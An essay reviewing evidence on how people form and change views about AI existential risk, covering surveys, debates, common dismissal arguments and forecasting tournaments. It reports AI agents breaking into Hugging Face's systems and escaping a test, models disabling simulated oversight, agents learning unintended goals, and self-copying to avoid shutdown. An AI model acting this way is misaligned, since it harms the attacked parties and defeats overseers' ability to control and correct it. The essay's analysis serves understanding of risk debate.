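AI Impacts called it a "casual little survey", and it should not carry much weight. The main round had only about 45 people per argument, so the ranking could easily change in a repeat. Every argument, including the control, scored between 2 and 3 out of 5 for how compelling people found it. Participants in the first round were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them. One reader commented that adding counterarguments had reversed the direction of change. If so, an argument's effect depends greatly on whether people also hear the reply, which they usually do in public debate but not in most experiments.

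Experts do not seem easy to persuade either. Field gave AI researchers warnings to read, but these did not clearly change their beliefs, although Stuart Russell's was rated the most convincing. With roughly 22 people per text, only a large effect would have been visible.

### A Harvard talk and a public debate

Studies that ask people whether their views have changed can report much larger effects. Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Wilson reports that 79 per cent then said they were more concerned and 21 per cent much more concerned. But someone who has just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and may have forgotten how concerned they were before.

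Kestin and Soares (2026) improved on this in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* by asking the same questions twice. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed the subject for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who raised counterarguments. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

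About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed surveys both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. In the second survey, 29 people chose a higher range than in the first, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The median answer moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, which overstates the change, since the average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

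People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but a change in only two people doesn't need an explanation.

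The paper compares two hypotheses, that upward moves were more likely than downward ones and that both were equally likely, and reports that the upward shift was 3,734 times more probable under the first. This is strong evidence that the shift was not due to chance, but it does not show what caused it. Little else can have happened to the audience in about an hour, so the talk is the most likely cause of at least part of the shift. But people may also have felt pressure, even in an anonymous poll, to agree with the speaker they had just heard, or may have thought harder about the question the second time. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people Soares failed to persuade were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the reported average rise is too high.

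A control group would have helped with most of this. The organisers could have randomly split the people who wanted to attend, offered one group a talk on another subject, and given both groups the same two surveys. Any extra change in opinion among those who heard Soares would then have been due to his event, provided few people dropped out. A third survey a month later could have shown whether the change lasted.

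Even that would only have shown how the talk affects people who choose to attend. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of the matched participants already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 70 per cent of American voters had agreed with the same sentence in a 2023 poll, as had about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who would not choose to attend might find the talk less persuasive, or it might persuade them more because they had never heard the argument.

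A debate in June 2023 had the opposite result. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. At the start, 67 per cent of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a 3-point swing against them. LeCun and Mitchell therefore won under the organisers' rules, although most voters still thought AI was a threat.

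In a separate notice, Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions, but the 3-point swing does not show that. The swing would have been the same if 20 per cent of the audience had moved to one side and 17 per cent to the other, and 37 per cent would then have changed their minds.

Even the direction of the swing is doubtful. According to readers commenting on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the voting system failed at the end and the audience had to vote by email. If a few more of LeCun's supporters than Bengio's voted by email, that alone could explain a 3-point swing. The small net change is not very surprising, even though 92 per cent of the audience had said before the debate that they could change their minds. Forecasters with opposing views have largely failed to persuade each other in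 much longer discussions.

In another debate about AI, the result depended on who voted. Vice's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence* reports that 59 per cent of the live audience ended up voting for the motion, which was sceptical of AI's promise, and 30 per cent voted against it. Online, 40 per cent voted for it and 60 per cent against, but that majority came from only about 140 voters, all of whom had chosen to take part.

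## Who dismisses the risk, and the reasons they give

Polls show how many people doubt that AI is dangerous, but they seldom record why. People give their reasons in posts, speeches and essays, which are much less representative than a good poll.

### Where people dismiss the risk

Two studies of Twitter offer some systematic evidence, though it is old and only indirectly about dismissal. Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati (2017) compared experts and general users who posted about AI. Both groups were optimistic, but the experts were more negative than the general users. Pew found the opposite in 2024, with experts far more hopeful than the public. Both results may be right, because people who choose to post about AI are probably keener on it than people a pollster picks at random.

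In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, Neri and Cozman (2020) used Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 to find out when users began to associate AI with risk. Users mostly associated it with existential risk, and this became popular after the last quarter of 2014. No disaster had prompted the change, which Neri and Cozman attribute to experts taking public positions. This fits the timing of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the newspaper article by Hawking, Russell and their colleagues, which both appeared that year. The study does not identify who dismissed the warnings.

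Evidence about dismissal on Reddit, Hacker News and YouTube is mostly anecdotal. Fast and Horvitz tracked Reddit discussions about losing control of AI, but did not count the people who scoffed at the idea. Commenters are usually a small part of a site's readership, so mocking replies are poor evidence of what other readers believe.

Some of the most vocal people who dismiss the risk expect AI to advance quickly. Prakash Narayanan, who has nearly 60,000 followers on X, expects AI to start improving itself within a year. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, an interview with Shapira, he gave a 5 per cent chance that all humans will have replaced their bodies with silicon by 2050, but put the chance of doom by then at "literally zero". He reasons that no single system can take over because many AI systems will compete and somebody has to pay for every data centre. He also claimed that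 all economists agree with him, though Shapira has debated one, Noah Smith, who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent.

Politicians can disregard a risk without denying it. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump proposed calling AI "super intelligence" and said that whoever wins it "wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). A leader who describes AI as a race has a reason not to slow down, whether or not he thinks machine takeover is likely.

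Jensen Huang of Nvidia came closer to dismissal when he accused Hinton of frightening people without evidence. Yet when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Nvidia responded by launching an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort.

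Other executives and politicians warn of the danger. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has written that people might lose control of AI that improves itself. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by demanding a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A few quotations from famous people don't show what most politicians or executives think.

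### "It is science fiction"

The computer scientist Cal Newport complains in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that people who discuss the dangers of a superintelligent machine skip the question of how anyone would build it. As a comparison, he says he will start worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once someone convinces him that people are close to cloning dinosaurs. He argues that nobody needs to plan for something that nobody knows how to make, though he doesn't claim that a frightening story about it must be false.

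One of Newport's reasons now looks outdated. He wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstrations, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents got into another company's systems. A better reason today is that AI agents still seem unable to do open-ended AI research, which they would need to do to redesign themselves. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reported early evidence of this from two case studies in an August 2026 essay, which they list in *At a glance*. But that is a much weaker claim than Newport's, and because well-funded companies have already built AI that can do harm, people might still reasonably care about how it is contained.

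A cruder version of the argument is that machine takeover happens in films, so it won't happen in life. Films are not evidence either way. Jules Verne wrote about travelling to the Moon a century before anyone went. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* suggests that AI companies avoid accountability because their plan sounds so ludicrous.

The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that this reaction leads people to dismiss too much, because many find a rogue machine implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give, which would also make it easier for people to create other dangerous technologies. Newport can fairly ask anyone who predicts a takeover to explain how today's systems would lead to it, but the prediction's resemblance to a film should not affect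 how we judge it.

### "People always panic about new technology"

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. She compared many of the children's habits to an alcoholic's drinking. Americans had owned 6,000 radio sets in 1922 and owned 44 million by 1940. Many parents today would be pleased if their children listened to a radio play.

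In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben uses this example to introduce a four-stage cycle. People become worried about a new technology, often because they blame it for a wider change in society. Politicians take up the worry, which makes them look protective, but leave scientists to find the answer. The scientists start almost from nothing because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology. Before they reach useful conclusions, another technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

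Some of these panics did harm. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comic books contributed to children's bad behaviour, and his work helped bring in laws restricting comics. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed video games and song lyrics for it.

Orben's examples are mostly about children and entertainment, so they are a poor guide to machines that can act by themselves. In her account, people moved on from the old fears without evidence ever settling them, so she does not show that the fears were all false. She even cites an argument for acting early from the philosopher David Collingridge, who pointed out that by the time a technology's harms become obvious, society has usually come to depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Orben nonetheless considers the precautionary principle, which would restrict a technology before anyone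 has proved it harmful, an extreme solution that could hold back useful progress.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner tested the claim that caution often leads to needless rules. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that someone had called over-regulation or a false alarm. Most came from a few works, several of them by critics of regulation. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with high confidence that the risk did not exist.

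Only four of the 88 cases qualified: the artificial sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, a disease of corn, and swine flu. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. In another third, the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. In the rest, regulators had never acted, or critics had looked at only one of several possible harms, or action against one risk had threatened to create another.

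Only 4 of the critics' 88 examples of false alarms held up, which is embarrassing for them. But this does not mean that only 4 in 88 warnings are false. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism did not qualify because no regulator acted on it, though many people would call it a false alarm. Some of the undecided cases may also prove harmless. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, but they cannot establish this from a collection of supposed false alarms, because it includes no matching count of missed warnings.

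The table shows how differently past cases can turn out. The last row comes from ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*.

| Alarm | What happened | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Radio and film crime dramas, 1941 | The worry faded as newer media arrived | Probably exaggerated, though evidence did not end the worry |
| Swine flu, 1976 | The government began vaccinating everyone, and no epidemic came | False alarm |
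| Acid rain, 1980s | Researchers found damage to some sensitive mountain forests | Real risk, though critics had called it a scare |
| MMR vaccine and autism, 1998 | Large studies found no link | False, but outside Hansen and Tickner's definition |
| The year 2000 computer fault | Engineers did a great deal of repair work beforehand | A false alarm or a successful warning |

ITWeb cites the year 2000 computer bug as an example of exaggeration, because talk of an apocalypse made a fixable problem seem beyond human control. Others could cite it as a warning that worked, because when people take a warning seriously and nothing terrible happens, it can be hard to tell whether they prevented a disaster or were never in danger of one.

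The choice of cases therefore largely decides the answer. A person who compares AI with radio and comics finds a list of fears that faded. The first volume in the European series contained only early warnings that people had failed to act on, so a person who compares AI with those cases finds that every warning was justified. *Precedents for the unprecedented*, a catalogue on the forum LessWrong, has the same bias, because its author deliberately collected patterns that had already caused serious harm to support concern about superintelligence. There is no agreed way to choose the right list for AI, and no list could include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it.

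The swine flu case is a better guide to acting under such uncertainty. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. New strains had always led to major epidemics before, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country at a cost of $135 million. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when it became clear that the epidemic was not coming, and the programme led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Other officials feared that it would then reach people too late. They may have been right, but the proposal shows that people could prepare for a danger without fully believing in it.

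### "The warnings are marketing"

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and turns its promises into threats. Vice, in *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, applied the idea to fears that a machine will fire nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips. A critic can be sincere and still make this mistake, which is to believe the company's marketing.

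Ball similarly says that enthusiasts and doomsayers are closer than they seem, since both proclaim the awesome power of AI. O'Sullivan (2025) makes a more political version of the argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accusing technology leaders of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. If governments believe this, the companies may end up writing their own rules.

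Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, shared a commentary by Martin Alderson whose title asked whether the attack on Hugging Face was really "a very bad marketing stunt". Willison had been puzzled that OpenAI failed to notice what its agents were doing. But the attack would have been an odd way to market them, because OpenAI had to admit that it had attacked another company by accident and had not known. That admission was unlikely to reassure customers who were considering giving the same agents access to their files.

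Marketing also cannot explain where the warnings came from, since Turing, Wiener and Good had no AI company to promote. ITWeb compares AI companies with the tobacco and oil industries. But tobacco firms worked to weaken measures against smoking, and an oil company publicly contradicted its own climate projections, whereas AI leaders publicly warn of a danger from their products. The comparison supports the fear that companies will try to influence the rules, but not the idea that the danger is invented.

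Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have selfish reasons for backing a slowdown, but add that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. This seems right. A company's commercial motive is a good reason to test independently what it says its models can do and to read its proposals for regulation closely, but it is not evidence that the models are harmless.

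### "The warnings distract from present harm"

Sinha complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" the discussion of AI in September 2026, and estimates that this has happened at least once a year since an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in large AI experiments. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel made a related complaint in 2024, when he criticised scholars for studying much-hyped technologies that few people used yet instead of ones that were already hurting people. His complaint fits AI less well now that about half of American adults use chatbots, though it still applies to harms that nobody has suffered.

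In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk that shares its title with Bostrom's book, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski makes the argument with a story from the Manhattan Project. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, and found that it would not. Cegłowski compares people who worry about superintelligence to scientists so absorbed in this question that they forget they are also building nuclear weapons. He argues that the serious problems are surveillance, people using machines to exploit others, and careless designers who build immoral behaviour into automated systems.

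His story also supports the other side. The physicists were right to do the calculation, and it did not stop anyone from worrying about nuclear war. Experiments have found little evidence that headlines about extinction make readers care less about immediate harms, though they don't show how those headlines affect funding and staffing.

Some work would help with both problems. ITWeb says people should ask "Who approves deployment?" and "Who checks the outputs?", and someone who fears losing control of AI would ask the same questions. The conflict arises when work helps with only one problem, such as research on controlling machines far more capable than any that exist.

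Whether that research is a distraction depends on how likely the danger is. Spending much money on the research would be foolish if the chance of extinction were one in a billion, but calling it a distraction would be odd if the chance were 5 per cent, the median answer among researchers in one survey. So the argument is useful for deciding how to divide a budget only after someone has given another reason to think the danger is small.

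### "Clever people have talked themselves into it"

Cegłowski's talk, subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", is best known, though, for its argument that intelligent people are especially good at building long chains of reasoning and then trusting whatever conclusion they reach. "AI risk is string theory for computer programmers", he says, because it is fun, interesting and impossible to test with current technology. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) was still recommending the talk to readers ten years later.

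He sets out six premises behind Bostrom's argument:

1. Minds exist, so building one is possible in principle.
2. The brain is made of ordinary matter.
3. Minds much more intelligent than ours are possible.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics.
6. It would want to improve itself, and could do so repeatedly.

The six premises are less likely to all be true than any one of them is alone. Suppose a listener thinks each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all six are true is then 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. People who find every step convincing easily forget this. But even 26 per cent would be terrifying if the six premises together led to disaster, and the first two are much more than 80 per cent likely to be true. Other routes to catastrophe,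 such as the misuse that worries Nielsen, do not require all six premises.

Cegłowski also attacks the steps directly, often with jokes. He argues that great intelligence does not guarantee power over less intelligent creatures, since even Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. He also cites the Australian soldiers who tried to destroy the emus with machine guns in the 1930s and failed. These examples are good evidence that intelligence has limits in a particular contest, but much weaker evidence about who ends up in charge, because humans still govern Australia and most cat owners eventually get their cats to the vet.

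Cegłowski also doubts that a machine would want to take over. He expects complex minds to have complex motives, and gives the example of his smartest roommate, who spent his days playing video games. This is a fair objection to assuming that intelligence brings ambition. It is less reassuring about AI agents, because companies train them to finish tasks and customers would complain if they didn't.

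One of his objections is that people cannot even build a secure webcam, so they could hardly design a machine whose values would survive thousands of rounds of self-improvement. But this is a strong argument against trusting a plan to make superintelligence safe, and so a reason to fear anyone who builds it.

The objection that nobody can test these ideas was reasonable in 2016 but is much weaker now. Researchers have since watched agents learn goals that their trainers did not intend, and models disable simulated oversight in laboratory tests. The attack on Hugging Face happened outside the laboratory. None of this tests what a superintelligent machine would do, so the most extreme claims still rest mainly on reasoning.

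Cegłowski offers listeners who cannot refute the reasoning another way to dismiss it. He asks them to imagine strangers in funny robes arriving at the door with brilliant arguments that a UFO is coming. Taking the "inside view" means examining those arguments, while taking the "outside view" means noticing the robes, the beads and the remote compound, and deciding that this is a cult. He sees similar warning signs in AI safety, including promises of immortality, urgent requests for money and a godlike being at the centre.

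The outside view is sensible advice for someone who is easily persuaded, as Cegłowski says he is, but its result depends on who is giving the warnings. Since 2016 they have included Hinton, Bengio and many ordinary AI researchers who give extinction a chance of several per cent. LeCun and others in the same field say these warnings should be ignored, so the outside view no longer gives such a clear answer.

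### "AI is normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most careful of these arguments, and they accept that AI will change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They reject treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent.

They base their case on the delay between inventing a technology and feeling its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, divide this process into four stages: developers improve a model, developers turn it into useful products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to fit them. Each stage has its own delays, which a more capable model cannot simply remove. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology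 from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are well known. The delays give people many chances to intervene, so Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the ability to adapt to unforeseen harms.

They distinguish alignment, which means giving a system goals that match what people want, from control, which means limiting what it can do whatever its goals are. They think control without alignment is possible and not especially hard. In the original essay, they also expect people to require a system to do well on unimportant jobs before trusting it with important ones, so a system that took commands too literally would fail early. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

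Narayanan and Kapoor also make the testable predictions that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The writer Scott Alexander objected that humans did not evolve to be perfect forecasters, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability comes more from tools and training than from biology, and that a good team with simple software can already achieve most of the accuracy the evidence allows.

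AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough. A shorter reply on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, points out that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI will keep behaving like earlier inventions.

The events of July 2026 challenge the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks appear "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", but OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. The two could reasonably answer that giving agents tools and a route to the outside world is already a kind of deployment, and that people did regain control. But that would mean the danger arises in the laboratory, where the slow pace at which airlines and hospitals adopt technology offers no protection. The events also suggest that control is harder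 in practice than in principle, at least for a company that is rushing.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the economy is much stronger than their argument about safety, and they say a reader can accept one without the other. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform most jobs within a year or two, but a weaker reason to dismiss machine takeover, which might need only a few badly guarded systems. They also warn that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

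### The smoke-filled room

People may also ignore a danger because everyone around them does. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of those who sat alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. When three participants sat together, somebody reported it in 38 per cent of the groups. When a participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10 per cent reported it.

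If three people together had each acted as they would have alone, at least one would have reported the smoke about 98 per cent of the time. Instead, each person seems to have seen the others looking calm and decided that nothing was wrong. Students who stayed put later explained the smoke as steam or vapour from the air conditioning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this to AI in a 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He argued that a fire alarm, besides giving evidence of a fire, lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave the building without looking foolish. He predicted that AI would have no such signal, and that people would wait for worry to become respectable, which might not happen before the danger arrived.

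Events in the autumn of 2026 looked a little like an alarm. Ball finds it odd that Jacob Coxon's resignation caused such a stir, because Coxon was repeating warnings that others had made for years. On Yudkowsky's theory, perhaps many people were already uneasy and the resignation gave them permission to say so. But the theory would have explained public silence equally well, so the reaction is weak evidence for it. Polls also found substantial worry about AI long before Coxon resigned, which suggests that many people were already willing to tell pollsters they were worried.

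The more serious problem is that Latané and Darley knew there was smoke because they had put it there. If the vapour were only harmless steam, two people could still sit quietly because each was copying the other. Showing that people have a social reason to disbelieve in a danger does not show that it exists.

Social explanations of alarm also leave open whether the alarm is justified. Orben describes how a worry grows as respected figures speak up and politicians see an opportunity. Cegłowski thinks the idea of superintelligence appeals to religious instincts. An engineer whose colleagues all expect catastrophe may become frightened for the same reason the students stayed calm.

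A social explanation of a belief matters when it shows that someone would have held the belief whatever the facts were. If ten engineers became afraid by listening to one another, or ten commenters learned to scoff on the same forum, their opinions are not independent and should count for less. This does not change the strength of the original arguments.

Shapira asked Prakash Narayanan whether an event far more shocking than the attack on Hugging Face could make him take doom seriously. Narayanan answered that he already expected much crazier things to happen, but that he had completely ruled out the death of all humans. Under the ordinary rules of probability, new evidence multiplies the odds a person already gives, so no evidence can raise odds of zero. For the same reason, no good news could lower the estimate of somebody who is absolutely certain of doom.

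## Forecasting tournaments and the record of past predictions

People who cannot judge the arguments about AI can still compare the two sides' past predictions. Researchers have been predicting the future of AI since the 1950s, and some of those predictions are now old enough to check.

### The pioneers and their dates

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do any work a man could do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. All three predictions failed, and people who think today's forecasts are hype still quote them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the pioneers' best-known critic, was right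 that they were far too confident, but he also mocked the weakness of chess programs in 1965 and lost to one in 1967.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, so knowing about AI did not seem to help people predict its future.

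Muehlhauser (2016) examined whether past hype about AI is a good reason to discount present claims. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks, not human-level machines. On this account, a small group of founders was badly overconfident once, rather than the field promising human-level AI every decade and failing to deliver it. That is a good reason to distrust founders, but one episode is too little evidence to estimate an error rate.

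Long-range forecasts on other subjects offer little more help. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in old forecasts that covered ten years or more, and found many of them too vague to judge. Even when a forecast was precise, the information needed to check it could be hard to find.

### The 2022 tournament

A forecasting tournament avoids both problems because participants give numbers and the organisers decide in advance what would count as being right. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, held a tournament about threats to humanity with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the institute's superforecasters either finished in the top 2 per cent of a tournament sponsored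 by an American intelligence research agency or did very well on a public forecasting site.

Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them online with others from their own group, and later worked in mixed teams. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

If humanity went extinct by 2100, nobody would be left to collect a prize for predicting it. For the long-run questions, the organisers therefore asked participants to predict how the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and rewarded those who came closest. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had recommended this kind of test for questions that are hard to score in the usual way. The organisers also offered prizes for explanations that persuaded other people.

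The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
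| Extinction caused by AI (AI experts only) | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' and fairly close to the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. But the superforecasters did not dismiss AI, and both groups gave it the largest share when the organisers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on preventing such disasters.

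The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend four months debating the end of the world may well consider it more likely than their colleagues do.

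Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk. Superforecasters did better than experts on this test, but their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say, so the result is weaker evidence in their favor than it seems.

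The wording of the questions may also have affected the answers. In the institute's experiment, college graduates gave far lower estimates after seeing the odds of rare events. A staff member expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but the tournament did not test them for it.

### Four months without agreement

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes how the organisers hoped that subject experts and skilled forecasters would learn from each other and converge. The two groups mostly didn't, even with money on offer for persuading the other side.

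Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimate does suggest a blind spot. The forecasts are weaker evidence of bias, since someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable would also expect the next few years to be fairly normal.

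The format may be partly to blame. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement remembered waiting more than a week for replies, reading hasty notes, and working with a dozen mostly anonymous users. Such conditions would make it hard to change anyone's mind.

### Which forecasts came true

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. AI progressed much faster than either group had expected. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual result.

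| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four, but they were still surprised. On average, they gave what happened about a 25% chance, and the superforecasters gave it about 10%. The four results are also not independent, because the same improvement in language models drove all of them.

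*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, where the actual scores were at the very top of the range they had thought possible. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, had already seen the same mistake in forecasts from 2021 to 2023.

Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress, though. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that found weak evidence that forecasters had overestimated it. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists misses in both directions. AI learned to write simple sorting programs in 2021, five years before the forecast date, but it had still not matched the best humans at *Angry Birds*, which forecasters had expected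 by 2020, or at folding laundry.

The experts' advantage on AI also disappears in the scores for all the subjects together. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Yet the typical participant did no better than two very simple rules, one of which assumed that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. (The rules had an easy time, because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.)

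Forecasts about green technology suggest that specialists' optimism about AI may have proved right partly by luck. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts were also further off than superforecasters about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. If specialists generally expect a lot from the technologies they know, their forecasts will seem accurate whenever one of those technologies advances quickly.

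The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would help identify whose long-term estimates to trust, but it found no significant relationship between accuracy and those estimates. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently give higher or lower risks of extinction than the least accurate quarter. This result could still change, since the next large set of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent.

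### What eight weeks of argument left standing

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and only one subject. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement suggested the concerned participants. The groups therefore represented strongly opposed positions, not typical experts or forecasters.

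The sceptics and the concerned participants read, wrote and talked by video for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a takeover that left most people alive and prosperous would not have counted.

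Even the small fall may not have been due to persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the estimates changed so little.

The organisers then asked which events before 2030 would change the participants' minds. One of the best candidates was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if a group found this, and the concerned would be reassured if none did. But the institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about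 21.5. The escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 probably shifted some participants' views, though escaping a test does not show that the agents could survive determined attempts to switch them off.

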